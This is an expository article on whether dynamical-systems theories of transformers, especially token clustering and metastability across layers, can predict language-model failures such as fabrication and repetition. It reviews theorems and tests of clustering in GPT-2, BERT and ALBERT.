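# Can dynamical-systems theories of transformers predict where language models fail?

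## Transformers as dynamical systems, and what counts as a prediction

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that take in a sequence of words and predict the next one. Engineers know every arithmetic operation inside a transformer, but this does not tell them when a model will invent a court case or get stuck on a phrase. Since about 2020, some mathematicians and physicists have approached the problem with dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of anything that changes step by step under a rule, from pendulums to magnets. If a language model is such a system, its failures may be states it enters, and someone who knew the rule well enough could predict when it will enter them. How realistic this is depends on what exactly is changing and what counts as a successful prediction.

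### How a transformer produces text

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that can run to tens of thousands of entries in a large model. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. Each layer adds to the vectors instead of overwriting them, so what it adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each token position the residual stream. It is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far.

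Each layer has two main parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. For the token at position i, it computes a similarity score sᵢⱼ with every position j on which that token may draw (in a model that writes text, the token itself and those before it). The score is the inner product of the two tokens' vectors after two learned matrices, called query and key, have transformed them. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

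aᵢⱼ = exp(β sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(β sᵢₖ)

Attention multiplies each token's vector by a third learned matrix, called the value matrix, and gives token i the average of the results under these weights. The inverse temperature β sets how sharply attention concentrates on the best match. If three tokens score 1, 0.5 and 0, their weights are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 with β = 1. With β = 10, the best match gets more than 99% of the weight. Real models run several such computations, called heads, in parallel in every layer.

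The other part is a small feed-forward network, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each token's vector separately. Rigollet (2026) points out in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* that tokens interact only in the attention part. This is one reason theorists who think of tokens as particles tend to study attention and leave out the MLP.

Layer normalization keeps the vectors at a manageable size. According to *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023), its most common form divides each vector by its length and then rescales the coordinates by learned factors. Without the rescaling, every vector would lie on a sphere of radius one, where only its direction matters, and most of the mathematics treats vectors as points on that sphere. The GPT and LLaMA families, however, normalize only the copy of the vector that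 enters a layer, so the vectors in the residual stream keep their different lengths.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The decoding temperature sets how random the pick is. At temperature zero, the rule always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

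### Fixed points, basins and slow places

A dynamical system consists of a state and a rule that turns the present state into the next one. For example, the state could be a single number x and the rule could be "halve it and add one". Starting from 10, the path runs 6, 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25 and approaches 2. The rule sends 2 to itself, so 2 is a fixed point, and each step halves the distance to it from any starting point. Galor (2005), in *Discrete Dynamical Systems*, gives the general case: the rule ax + b has the fixed point b/(1 − a) whenever a differs from 1, and all paths converge to it exactly when a lies between −1 and 1. When a = −1, a path that starts anywhere other than the fixed point alternates between two values forever, which is the simplest example of a cycle.

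An attractor is a fixed point, a cycle or a larger set that nearby paths approach. Its basin is the set of starting points whose paths approach it. *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001) defines a point as belonging to the basin if its path eventually enters and stays within every neighbourhood of the attractor, however small. In the halving example, the basin is the entire number line, so the starting point doesn't affect the outcome. A more useful picture for studying language model failures is a rule whose outcome depends on the starting point. For example, the rule that sends x to (3x − x³)/2 has attractors at 1 and −1 and a fixed point at 0 between them. Small positive numbers approach 1 and small negative numbers approach −1, so a tiny difference in the starting point can change the outcome.

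Under the same rule, a path that starts at 0.0001 is still below 0.006 after ten steps, passes 0.6 at step 22, and has almost reached 1 by step 25. An observer who stopped at step ten would have reported a system at rest near 0. A state that lasts a long time but not forever is called metastable. The distinction between metastable and permanent states matters a good deal for networks that have only a few dozen layers.

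The slope of the rule determines whether nearby states move away from a fixed point, as they do at 0, or toward it, as they do at 1. At 0 the slope is 1.5, so small deviations grow by half at each step; at 1 it is zero, so they vanish almost at once. When the state is a vector, the slope is replaced by the Jacobian, a table of numbers that records how much each coordinate of the next state changes when one coordinate of the present state changes slightly. If all its eigenvalues (roughly, its stretching factors) are smaller than one in size at a fixed point, small disturbances there die out. Mixed cases are common. Galor works through a two-coordinate system that doubles one coordinate and halves the other, so paths approach the fixed point in one direction and move away in the other. Such a point is called a saddle. The Jacobian can show that a fixed point attracts its immediate neighbours,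 but not how far the basin extends, which is usually what one would want to know about a failure.

### Three clocks

"Time" can mean several things in a language model. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) distinguish four axes along which something evolves when a model runs (token positions, layers, generated tokens, and exchanges with the outside world) and treat training as a slower loop around all four. Theories of failure mostly use three of these axes: layers within one pass, tokens generated one after another, and turns of a conversation. The paper gives the example of a flight-booking assistant whose short reply takes eleven generation steps. In a network as deep as GPT-3, that reply would take 1,056 layer updates within a single turn.

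On the layer clock, the state is the whole set of token vectors, and one step is one layer. Geshkovski and colleagues, like others in this line of work, replace the layer number with continuous time and study the tokens as an interacting particle system. Real networks fit the textbook picture badly because they stop after a fixed number of steps and because each layer normally has its own learned weights. The rule therefore changes at every step, and a fixed point of layer 10 need not be a fixed point of layer 11. Their simplified model keeps the rule constant by giving every layer the same matrices, and it also drops the MLP and the multiple heads. Its theorems show that tokens eventually cluster when depth is unlimited.

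Token-by-token generation looks more like a textbook dynamical system, because the network applies the same weights at every step. But the state is the text so far, which grows with each token. *Chaos in reason* (2026) avoids this problem by tracking the internal vectors of a window of recent tokens and treating each step as a deterministic update of that window. This is reasonable under greedy decoding. At higher temperatures, each token is sampled, so one prompt can lead to many continuations, and a theory can at best give the probability of each.

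In a conversation, one step is a complete reply plus the response from a person, a program or another model. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe this outer system as unknown, only partly observed and outside the model's control. Two studies look for attractors in it. *Drift No More?* (2025) models the gradual drift of a dialogue as a random process that stays within bounds and has stable fixed points. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns on 20 controversial topics. The debates began in a shared region, but each model's debates ended in a region of their own. For every model, the distance to the nearest other model's region was 1.5 to 4.1 times the spread of its own endpoints, with both measured as squared distances. Reruns of selected debates with different random seeds ended in comparable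 places. Ko and Geiping rightly use the word attractor by analogy, because their map comes from a separate program that turns each finished reply into 384 numbers and has no direct connection with the vectors inside the debating models. Also, 20 turns are too few to establish where a conversation would end up in the long run.

A result on one of these clocks does not carry over to another without further argument. If all the token vectors in a pass end up pointing in nearly the same direction, the model need not write monotonous text. The next token depends on which direction that is, and two prompts can lead to different directions and so to different, sensible continuations. A model can also write the same sentence fifty times while the vectors within each pass remain well separated. To predict text from geometry, a theory must also describe how the final vector changes from one generated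 token to the next, and how that change affects the token the decoding rule selects.

### Fabrication, repetition and two kinds of collapse

Fabrication, which most of the literature calls hallucination, is fluent output that is false or unsupported. Alansari and Luqman (2025) define it in nearly those terms in *Large Language Models Hallucination*. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) limits "factual fabrication" to invented or unverifiable claims and separates it from factual contradiction, where a model gets a real fact wrong. Here, "fabrication" covers both. Falsehood is a relation between a text and the world, not a property of a model's vectors, so a theory of fabrication always needs outside labels to connect its geometry with the failure.

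Repetition is easier to identify, since anyone can check whether the text keeps repeating the same token, phrase or passage without moving on. It is also the failure that most resembles a mathematical cycle.

From here on, "collapse" means that the token vectors lose their differences as they pass through the network's layers, until all of them point in nearly the same direction. Geshkovski and colleagues list names other researchers have used for it, including rank collapse, oversmoothing and token uniformity. The usual measure is the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors, which is 1 when all the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when their directions are unrelated.

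In the news, "model collapse" usually means the decay of models that developers retrain on the output of earlier models. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes the extreme case, a loop with no human data, in which all the probability ends up on a single outcome. If a rare outcome is missing from one round's sample, a model that fits that sample exactly gives it probability zero, and it never comes back. In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) proved that this narrowing is unavoidable for a broad class of simple statistical models under standard maximum-likelihood fitting, and found that a single outside data point in each round can be enough to prevent it. They caution that neural networks, with their enormous numbers of parameters, operate in a very different regime. The retraining loop is a dynamical system, but its state is the model's parameters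 and each step is an entire round of training. The argument doesn't involve attention, and neither result concerns token vectors merging within a pass.

### Description, classification, forecast

Authors in this field speak of "predicting" model behaviour on the strength of very different kinds of evidence, and it helps to grade them.

The weakest grade is description, where the theory matches the internal geometry of a model. Geshkovski and colleagues fed one paragraph from a random Wikipedia entry to ALBERT XLarge v2, a trained language model, and plotted the inner products of all pairs of token vectors at successive layers. More and more of these inner products approached 1, as expected from the clustering theory. This is a reason to take the theory seriously as an account of what happens inside ALBERT, but the experiment didn't test whether the model got anything right or wrong, so it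 provides no information about errors.

In classification, a researcher collects outputs, has people or a reference source label them as good or bad, and looks for an internal quantity that separates the two groups. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) takes this approach. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case ranks above a randomly chosen good one; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. A good score can be useful in practice, for instance to flag answers for review, but it gives limited support for a theory. With thousands of internal quantities to choose from and labelled examples to guide the choice, some combination will often separate the groups whether or not the theory is correct. A detector may also use the vectors of an answer the model has already written, after the failure has happened.

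In a forecast, the theorist writes down what a model will do on new prompts before anyone runs it on them, using a formula whose constants were all fixed without those prompts. A tipping formula, which gives the number of good outputs before the first bad one, would count as a forecast if it calculated that number from the prompt alone and later runs confirmed it.

Even then, the forecast has to beat a simple baseline. Raw accuracy can be high even for a method with no predictive skill. Amo Alonso and Pavone cite a 2024 study in which leading legal AI tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, so a "forecaster" who declared every answer sound would have been right between two thirds and five sixths of the time. Forecasts of timing have a similar but less obvious problem. If a model has a constant 2% chance of error in each sentence, independent of everything before it, half of its texts will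 contain an error by the 35th sentence. A theory that placed a tipping point there would look accurate on average, although the model has no tipping point and the risk is the same in every sentence. To show that the dynamics contribute something, the theory has to predict which texts will fail early and which late, and do so better than the constant rate or other simple predictors, such as the length of the prompt or the probability the model assigns to its next token.

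## The theory that tokens cluster as they pass through layers

The most developed of these theories treats a transformer's layers as steps in time and its tokens as particles on a sphere that attract one another. Its main theorem is that, with unlimited depth, almost any set of tokens converges to a single point. Most later papers start from the version by Geshkovski and colleagues, which can be reached from an ordinary transformer in three steps.

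### From layers to moving particles

The first step is to treat depth as time. A layer takes a vector x from the residual stream and returns x + F(x), where F(x) is the update the layer computes. A computer can solve the differential equation dx/dt = F(x) in much the same way, by repeatedly adding Δt · F(x) to x for a short time step Δt. If each layer changes x only a little, the stack of layers roughly solves this equation, with t as depth. Geshkovski and colleagues use continuous time for convenience and note that the same techniques work layer by layer.

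Normalization keeps each token on the unit sphere, so a token can change direction but not length. Suppose attention pulls a token x toward some vector m. The part of m that points along x would only change x's length, so normalization cancels it. The rest of m, which is m − ⟨x, m⟩x, moves x along the sphere. Here ⟨x, m⟩ is the inner product of x and m.

The last step puts attention in place of F and strips it down. Besides dropping the MLP and the extra heads, the model sets the query, key and value matrices to the identity, so the similarity of two tokens is simply the inner product of their vectors. Token i then moves according to

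mᵢ = Σⱼ exp(β⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩) xⱼ / Σₖ exp(β⟨xᵢ, xₖ⟩)

dxᵢ/dt = mᵢ − ⟨xᵢ, mᵢ⟩ xᵢ

Each token moves toward a weighted average of all the tokens, in which nearer tokens count more and the token itself counts most. The subtraction in the second line exactly cancels the token's own contribution, so the attention it gives itself produces no movement. This explains most of the effect of β. If two tokens are at right angles and β = 1, each gives 27% of its weight to the other, and they begin to move closer. At β = 10 that share is about 0.005%, and they barely move.

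For two-dimensional vectors and β = 0, this is essentially the Kuramoto model, which physicists have used since the 1970s to study how coupled oscillators synchronize. Several proofs below adapt tools from that field.

### An energy that can only rise

The equation becomes easier to analyse if a constant, the number of tokens n, replaces the denominator in mᵢ. For this simplified version, Geshkovski and colleagues define an interaction energy:

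E = (1 / 2βn²) Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(β⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩)

It is large when tokens point in similar directions. With two tokens and β = 1, for instance, E is 0.77 when they are opposite, 0.93 at right angles and 1.36 when they coincide. The simplified dynamics always moves the tokens in the direction that raises E fastest, and the rate of increase works out as

dE/dt = (1/n) Σᵢ |dxᵢ/dt|²

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so E rises whenever any token is moving. E also rises under the original equation, which includes the denominator, but there the tokens follow the steepest path only under a different way of measuring distance. In both cases the tokens can never cycle, because a cycle would have to return E to an earlier, lower value. E is highest when all the tokens coincide.

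### Convergence to a single point

A system that always climbs can still get stuck below the top. The main theorem shows that this almost never happens when the vectors have three or more dimensions. For any number of tokens and any β ≥ 0, almost every starting arrangement converges to a single cluster. Two tokens at exactly opposite poles are an exception, because they stay there forever. Such exceptions have zero volume among all possible starts, so a random start avoids them with probability one.

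Rigollet outlines the proof, which came out of research on synchronization. The energy is an analytic function (one that equals its power series near every point), and a 1960s theorem by Stanisław Łojasiewicz guarantees that a path climbing such a function settles at a stationary point. The second step is to show that every stationary point except the single cluster is a saddle, from which some joint movement of the tokens still leads uphill. In three or more dimensions, there is a continuum of directions and only finitely many tokens, and pushing all the tokens in a well-chosen common direction brings them closer together. Finally, a standard result about saddles implies that the set of starting positions that lead to them has zero volume. The argument for the second step fails on a circle, but a separate 2025 proof covers that case.

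This theorem does not establish how fast the tokens converge. Geshkovski and colleagues show that if all tokens start in the same open hemisphere, their distance from the final point shrinks exponentially. If that hemisphere is the northern half of a globe, every other token is at least as far north as the southernmost one, so their combined pull cannot move it further south. The lowest latitude therefore never falls, and it stops rising only when all the tokens have met. The proof requires the attention weights only to be positive, so it also holds for any query and key matrices, as long as the value matrix is the identity.

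Random tokens lie in a common hemisphere with probability one if there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, and with probability exactly one half if there are twice as many tokens as dimensions. The proof guarantees exponential convergence, but only at a rate of 1/(2n·exp(2β)). At that rate, for 100 tokens at β = 10, the remaining gap would take about 67 billion units of time to halve. The true rate may be much faster.

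For very many tokens, theorists use the mean-field limit, which describes the distribution of tokens over the sphere. Theorems about finitely many tokens do not automatically hold in this limit. A small difference between a finite sample and the limiting distribution can grow exponentially with time, so a good approximation at layer 10 may be useless at layer 1,000. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models*, found another obstacle. If a share 1 − ε of the tokens is at the north pole and the rest are at the south pole, no token moves, whatever ε is. The limit therefore has stationary states at a continuous range of energies, whereas Łojasiewicz's argument needs the stationary energies to be separate. This problem does not arise with n tokens, because ε can then only be a multiple of 1/n.

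Their main theorem avoids this problem for small β. If the initial distribution has a square-integrable density and a nonzero average vector, the tokens converge to a single point at least as fast as exp(−t/100), provided β is below a threshold that depends on the initial distribution. When β is small, all the attention weights are nearly equal, so the tokens drift toward their common average until nearly all of them lie in a small cap, where a stronger inequality applies. Some upper limit on β is necessary because, for β of 100 or more, Chen and colleagues construct an equilibrium that is not a single cluster.

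### The equal-angle case

One special case reduces the whole system to a single number. Suppose that every pair among the n tokens has the same inner product r. No token is then special, so the pairs stay equal to one another as r changes. To find the rate, take two tokens i and k and ask how the pull on i changes their inner product. Token k itself contributes 1 − r², each of the n − 2 others contributes r − r², and token i contributes nothing. Adding these up with their attention weights, and doubling because k moves as well, gives

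dr/dt = 2 exp(βr)(1 − r)(1 + (n − 1)r) / (exp(β) + (n − 1)exp(βr))

If the tokens start at right angles, r = 0 and the formula simplifies to 2/(exp(β) + n − 1). For n = 100, the starting rate is about 0.020 at β = 1 and 0.00009 at β = 10, which is about 220 times slower. The exp(β) term comes from each token's attention to itself. It is about 2.7 at β = 1, small compared with the 99 contributed by the other tokens, and about 22,000 at β = 10.

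Integrating the formula shows that r reaches 0.9 after 3.4 units of time at β = 1 and after about 237 units at β = 10. At β = 10, r grows very slowly for most of that time. It is still about 0.015 at time 96, passes 0.1 only around time 207, and then reaches 0.9 in another 30 units. If one layer counts as one unit of time, which is a rough conversion, the tokens in a network with GPT-3's 96 layers would collapse within a few layers at β = 1, but would still be almost at right angles after the last layer at β = 10.

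This case matters because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to one another. Geshkovski and colleagues proved that for random starts in enough dimensions, every pair of tokens stays close to the equal-angle solution with probability at least 1 − 2n²d^(−1/64), where d is the dimension. The exponent is so small that the bound is useless in practice. With 32 tokens, it is positive only when d exceeds 10²¹¹. Their simulations support the prediction at much lower dimensions. With 32 tokens and over a thousand random starts per setting, the boundary between clustered and unclustered runs moved toward the equal-angle prediction as d rose from 8 to 128, and was close to it at 1,024.

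The same calculation shows that normalization affects how fast tokens cluster. When a model normalizes the residual stream itself, as in the equation above, 1 − r eventually shrinks like exp(−2t). According to Rigollet, it shrinks only like 1/t² with the normalization used in GPT and LLaMA, because vectors in the residual stream can grow longer and the same pull turns a long vector less than a short one. The tokens still form a single cluster, but much later.

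### Clusters that last for a long time

When β is large, tokens rarely go straight to a single point. Geshkovski and colleagues simulated tokens placed randomly on a circle and found that the tokens settled into two groups at β = 4 and three at β = 9, and stayed that way for some time. They could not explain this and listed it as an open problem. Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues proved a version of it in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (2024). If the tokens start in separate groups that are tight enough compared with the gaps between them, each group first contracts almost to a point, and the groups then stay apart for a time that grows exponentially with β.

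Suppose every token in a group has an inner product of at least 1 − ε with the group's centre, and α is the largest possible inner product between members of different groups, with some allowance for drift. The groups then remain separate until at least time (ε/n)·exp((1 − α)β). The theorem applies only if 1 − α is greater than 8ε + log(2n²/ε)/β. For 100 tokens in two groups at right angles, with ε = 0.01, this condition requires β to be above about 27. At β = 30, the theorem guarantees that the groups stay separate for nearly 9,000 units of time.

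The paper also presents a simulation with five tokens on a circle at β = 4. By time 9, the tokens within each of two groups had essentially merged, and the two groups lasted until about time 356. The simulation illustrates metastability well, but it does not test the theorem, because the theorem's condition cannot hold for five tokens at such a low β. Metastability evidently occurs well outside the range where anyone has proved it.

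Mergers are slow for the same reason as in the equal-angle case. A token in a tight cluster gives nearly all its attention to that cluster, so it is pulled mostly toward where it already is. The pull from another cluster, at inner product c with the first, is weaker by a factor of about exp(−β(1 − c)), so a merger takes a time on the order of exp(β(1 − c)). At β = 50 this is about 150 units for clusters with inner product 0.9 and 22,000 for clusters with inner product 0.8. The closest pair therefore merges while the others hardly move, then the next closest pair, and so on. The energy E stays flat for long stretches and jumps at each merger.

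A network that stops during one of the flat stretches would output several distinct clusters of tokens. Geshkovski and colleagues regard this as desirable, since a single cluster would make the tokens indistinguishable. Rigollet reports two separate analyses of simple one-dimensional settings, and in both, the number of clusters grows roughly as the square root of β.

### Three phases, and the low-temperature results of 2026

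Most results so far are for the case where the value matrix is the identity. Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2025), in *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime*, allow more general matrices. They let both the number of tokens and β grow without limit, with β growing slowly enough relative to the number of tokens. They find three phases on separate time scales.

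The first, the alignment phase, takes a time that does not depend on β. With a very large β, a token attends only to the place on the sphere that best matches its query. If tokens cover the entire sphere, there is always one at that place, so the direction of the pull depends only on the token's own position and the weight matrices. In this phase the tokens move independently of one another, and attention acts like an ordinary linear layer followed by normalization. Everything flattens onto a subspace, the one that the product VKᵀQ of the value, key and query matrices stretches most. (With identity matrices there is no such preferred subspace, and the phase disappears.)

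The heat phase follows, over a time proportional to β. Within the subspace, the density of tokens obeys the heat equation, which normally describes how heat spreads. If the value matrix is attractive, the equation runs in reverse, and slightly crowded tokens gather into clusters. If it is repulsive, the tokens spread out. In the attractive case, the pairing phase then merges the clusters one pair at a time, over times exponential in β.

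Bruno and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved only part of this. They have a full convergence theorem for the alignment phase under mild conditions on the matrices. Their analysis of the heat phase assumes that tokens already lie exactly in the subspace, that the matrices act there like multiples of the identity, and that a smooth solution exists, which is a strong assumption for a reversed heat equation. Their pairing result holds only until just before the first merger. Nobody has yet joined the phases into a single proof. In simulations with 10,000 tokens in three dimensions, clusters formed where the reversed heat equation predicted. However, the assumption that tokens cover the sphere looks doubtful in a real model, because a few thousand tokens in a few thousand dimensions leave nearly all of it empty.

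Alcalde, Riedl and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Concentration Phenomena of Mean-Field Transformers in the Low-Temperature Regime*, put numbers on the first phase. Low temperature here means large β. They identify the distribution that the tokens approach: each token's starting position, projected onto the top subspace and rescaled to length one. The distance from this target is at most the sum of two terms, roughly

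√(log(β + 1)/β) · exp(Ct) + exp(−ct)

The first term, the error from treating β as infinite, grows with time, while the second, the remaining distance to the subspace, shrinks. The tokens therefore come close to the subspace and stay there up to a time of order log β. Because log β is small, about 4.6 for β = 100, this phase could fit inside a network of ordinary depth. However, the constants C and c depend on the matrices and the dimension, so the theorem does not give a number of layers.

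In one simulation with 200 tokens at β = 100, Alcalde and colleagues chose matrices for which VKᵀQ favours the first coordinate axis and the value matrix alone favours the second. The tokens gathered along the first axis and later moved to the second. The switch came later when β was larger. Looking at the tokens early in the run would have suggested the wrong final state, as in the example of the path that lingers near 0 before it approaches 1. It is still a conjecture that the value matrix eventually determines where the tokens gather. The proved part requires VKᵀQ to be symmetric, and there is no reason to expect training to make it so.

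### Causal masks and the value matrix

All of this assumes that every token attends to every other, as in models that read a complete text. Models that generate text use a causal mask, which limits each token to itself and earlier tokens. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2024) adds this mask to the equation by stopping the sums for token i at j = i. Token 1 then acts on token 2, but not the reverse. The energy argument no longer applies, because the motion no longer climbs any single function.

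With a causal mask, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token attends only to itself, so with an identity value matrix it never moves. The second is drawn toward the first. Once these two are close together, the third is drawn toward both, and so on through the text. Karagodin and colleagues proved that, with this value matrix, the tokens converge to the first token's position from almost every starting arrangement, for any β and any query and key matrices. The general theorem without the mask requires much more restrictive conditions on the matrices.

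When the value matrix is not the identity, Karagodin and colleagues expect the end state to depend on the matrix's eigenvalue with the largest real part, whether that eigenvalue is positive or negative, and how many independent directions share it. They proved the result in the first row below and conjecture the rest from partial analysis and simulations.

| Top eigenvalue | Directions that share it | Where the tokens end up |
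|---|---|---|
| Positive | All | The first token's position |
| Positive | Two or more, but not all | One point in the subspace of those directions |
| Positive | One | Two opposite points |
| Negative | Two or more | A cloud around the subspace |
| Negative | One | Two clouds around opposite points |

Some attention heads in ALBERT have a negative top eigenvalue, as in the negative rows, and a model made only of such heads would keep its tokens apart.

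Tokens under causal masking also form long-lived clusters. In a simulation with 200 tokens on a circle at β = 64, seven clusters had formed by time 150 and were still there at time 500. Karagodin and colleagues can partly predict where such clusters will form. A token that starts far enough from all earlier tokens (a few multiples of 1/√β) is pulled only weakly, so it stays nearly still for a long time and later tokens collect around it. The researchers compare this to cars parking one after another along a kerb, where each new car needs a gap. The rule accounts for some of the clusters in the simulation. A looser version accounts for more of them, but its centres drift and sometimes merge, and the support for it is mostly numerical. This approach comes closer than anything else in the theory to a forecast from the starting positions alone, but it forecasts only how vectors will be arranged.

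An earlier model shows how much the end state depends on the value matrix and on normalization. *The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) does not confine tokens to a sphere, but rescales them to compensate for their growth. With an identity value matrix, the rescaled tokens converge to the origin or to the boundary of a convex polytope (a many-sided solid), and in simulations they nearly always gather at its corners. If the value matrix has a single, positive leading eigenvalue, they approach at most three parallel planes (hyperplanes, in higher dimensions). If the value matrix is minus the identity, the original tokens all shrink to the origin. The polytope depends on the prompt, and Geshkovski and colleagues know of no way to determine it in general except to run the entire dynamics. So even a complete theorem about the type of end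 state may not make the actual end state predictable in practice.

### How far the model is from a language model

Nearly all of these results assume that every layer has the same weights, which is true of ALBERT but not of most large language models. The proof for the masked case needs only positive, smoothly varying attention weights, which suggests that the result might still hold if the query and key matrices changed between layers, though nobody has shown this. A value matrix that changes between layers is a bigger problem, since the preferred direction could change before the tokens reached it.

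Bruno and colleagues describe the missing MLP as an extra drift on each token and say its effect still needs study. They warn that some choices of MLP and attention matrices could produce qualitatively different behaviour. A drift that sends different tokens in different directions could well keep a cluster from forming. The single-cluster theorems also concern infinite time, and when β is large, tokens can need far more layers to approach a single cluster than any network has.

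The theorems' equations contain no vocabulary and no decoding rule, so they cannot imply that a model will repeat a phrase or invent a fact. Geshkovski and colleagues suggest treating the distribution of the tokens' final positions as the probability distribution of the next word, so that a few tight clusters would mean a few likely continuations. But GPT-type models use only the last vector to choose the next word, so the spread of the tokens need not match the spread of the probabilities. Taken literally, the masked theorem would imply that the last vector ends up at the first token's position, so the next word would depend only on the first word of the prompt, which is not how any useful language model behaves. If the theory describes working models at all, it must do so through the temporary clusters, and whether trained models form them has to be measured.

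## Whether tokens cluster that way in trained models

Geshkovski and colleagues found the clustering they predicted in ALBERT XLarge, which uses the same weights in every layer, as their theorems assume. But they tested only one paragraph on one model, with no untrained network for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether the clusters came from training, the architecture or that paragraph. *Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, covers more models and more kinds of text, and includes untrained networks as controls.

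### Seven models and nine prompts

The post tests four sizes of GPT-2 (12 to 48 layers), BERT, ALBERT-base (768 dimensions) and ALBERT-xlarge (2,048 dimensions). GPT-2 has a causal mask, while in BERT and ALBERT every token attends to every other. ALBERT repeats a single layer, so it can run for any number of iterations. The post runs both versions for up to 48, although base was trained with 12 and xlarge with 24. The controls are ALBERT-base and GPT-2 Large with random weights.

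Eight of the prompts were real text of 23 to about 512 tokens, including a Wikipedia article on Charlotte Brontë, part of the *Iliad* in English, part of Camus's *L'Étranger* in French, Python code and mathematical notation. The ninth was a long string of full stops.

At each layer, the author scaled every token's vector to length one and computed the inner products of all pairs. The simplest summary is the share of pairs above 0.9:

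| Model | Share of pairs above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| ALBERT-base, 12 iterations | About 0 |
| ALBERT-base, well beyond 12 iterations | About 1 |
| ALBERT-xlarge, up to 48 iterations | Below 0.30 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.87–0.97 |
| GPT-2 Large and XL | 0.01–0.16 |
| Untrained ALBERT-base, from about layer 3 | 1 |
| Untrained GPT-2 Large | About 0.75 |

In the control runs, tokens clustered even in untrained models, so clustering does not require training. Untrained ALBERT's tokens collapsed to a single point by about the third layer on every prompt, and untrained GPT-2 Large had far more near-identical token pairs than the trained version. ALBERT's tokens probably collapse because random weights make attention nearly uniform, so each layer moves every token toward the average of all of them.

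A follow-up post, *transformers resist their own architecture*, concludes that the architecture pushes tokens together and that training produces weights that counteract this. The best evidence comes from the effective rank, which measures how many directions the token vectors occupy. In trained ALBERT-base, it began to fall only after about 12 iterations, the depth used in training. ALBERT-xlarge behaved similarly. Complete collapse, the end state in the main clustering theorem, occurred in an untrained network and in a trained one run past its training depth, but not in ALBERT at its normal depth.

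Tokens can remain distinguishable even when a high share of pairs are nearly identical. Suppose each vector is the sum of a part common to all tokens and an individual part at right angles to it, and that the common part is five times as long. Every pair then has an inner product of about 0.96, even if the individual parts are unrelated, and later layers could still use those parts. GPT-2 Small's high figures may partly reflect such a common component.

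A low share doesn't rule out clusters either. If half of 450 tokens belong to 50 equal clusters, only about 0.4% of all pairs share a cluster. The follow-up reports roughly these proportions for trained models, so this measure is good at detecting collapse but poor at detecting many small groups.

### Finding clusters and following them

The author used HDBSCAN to find small groups. This algorithm identifies dense regions, sets the number of clusters automatically and leaves out isolated points. It found about 50 clusters in every trained model, which together contained about half of the tokens. Untrained networks had fewer, tighter clusters.

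The author wonders whether the figure of 50 points to something universal about language models. It may instead result from giving every model the same prompts and analysing them all with the same settings. Those settings accept groups of only two tokens, and with a minimum that low, HDBSCAN can find small groups even among randomly scattered points. Neither post gives a count for such points, which would have been a useful comparison. The author also checked whether the groups were just copies of the same word. At layers where the arrangement was stable, groups of mutual nearest neighbours consisted mostly of different words. The first post calls these groups "semantic", although the label requires only that the tokens differ.

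Metastability also requires clusters to last. The author compared the geometry of neighbouring layers, counted how many tokens kept the same nearest neighbour, and looked for runs of layers in which the share of near-identical pairs stayed flat. All three measures showed stable stretches interrupted by abrupt changes. The first measure is weak evidence because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers should look alike with or without clusters. They did look alike in every model the follow-up compared.

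Tracking individual clusters is more direct. The author ran ALBERT-base for 48 iterations on the Wikipedia text, followed about 287 clusters, and recorded about 57 mergers. The clusters lasted about five layers on average and 27 at most. These lifetimes may be overestimated, because a cluster counted as the same one at the next layer if the two versions shared as little as a tenth of their combined members. Three quarters of the run also went beyond the depth used in training.

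The author reports a fast phase of cluster formation followed by a slow phase, but has withdrawn the numbers meant to compare them. The original ratio divided the length of the stable stretch on real text by the number of layers a model needed to collapse the string of full stops. BERT collapsed the string at layer 1 and scored 8, while GPT-2 Medium took until layer 10 and scored 0.45. The difference came almost entirely from how each model handles meaningless input. A revised ratio takes both durations from one real prompt, but it gives untrained ALBERT an excellent score, because a network that collapses by layer 3 and never changes again is scored as having a very long stable stretch. Trained models appear to form temporary groups of tokens, but it is not yet known whether the groups last long compared with the time they take to form.

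### What attention does with the clusters

In the theory, tokens in a tight cluster attend mostly to one another. To look for this pattern, the author treated each head's attention weights as a network and computed its Fiedler value, which is near 0 when the network almost splits into separate groups and higher when it is better connected. All of GPT-2's heads appeared to route attention within separate groups. The heads of untrained GPT-2 Large did too, with values of about 0.000, although random weights cannot have learned any routing. The causal mask alone can produce such low values because it removes every link from a token to later ones, so the author suspended the GPT-2 result.

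ALBERT has no causal mask to confound the comparison. With random weights, its heads had Fiedler values around 0.97, but some heads of the trained model had low values. ALBERT has evidently learned to direct attention within groups. The untrained model collapses without doing this, so such attention cannot be the cause of collapse.

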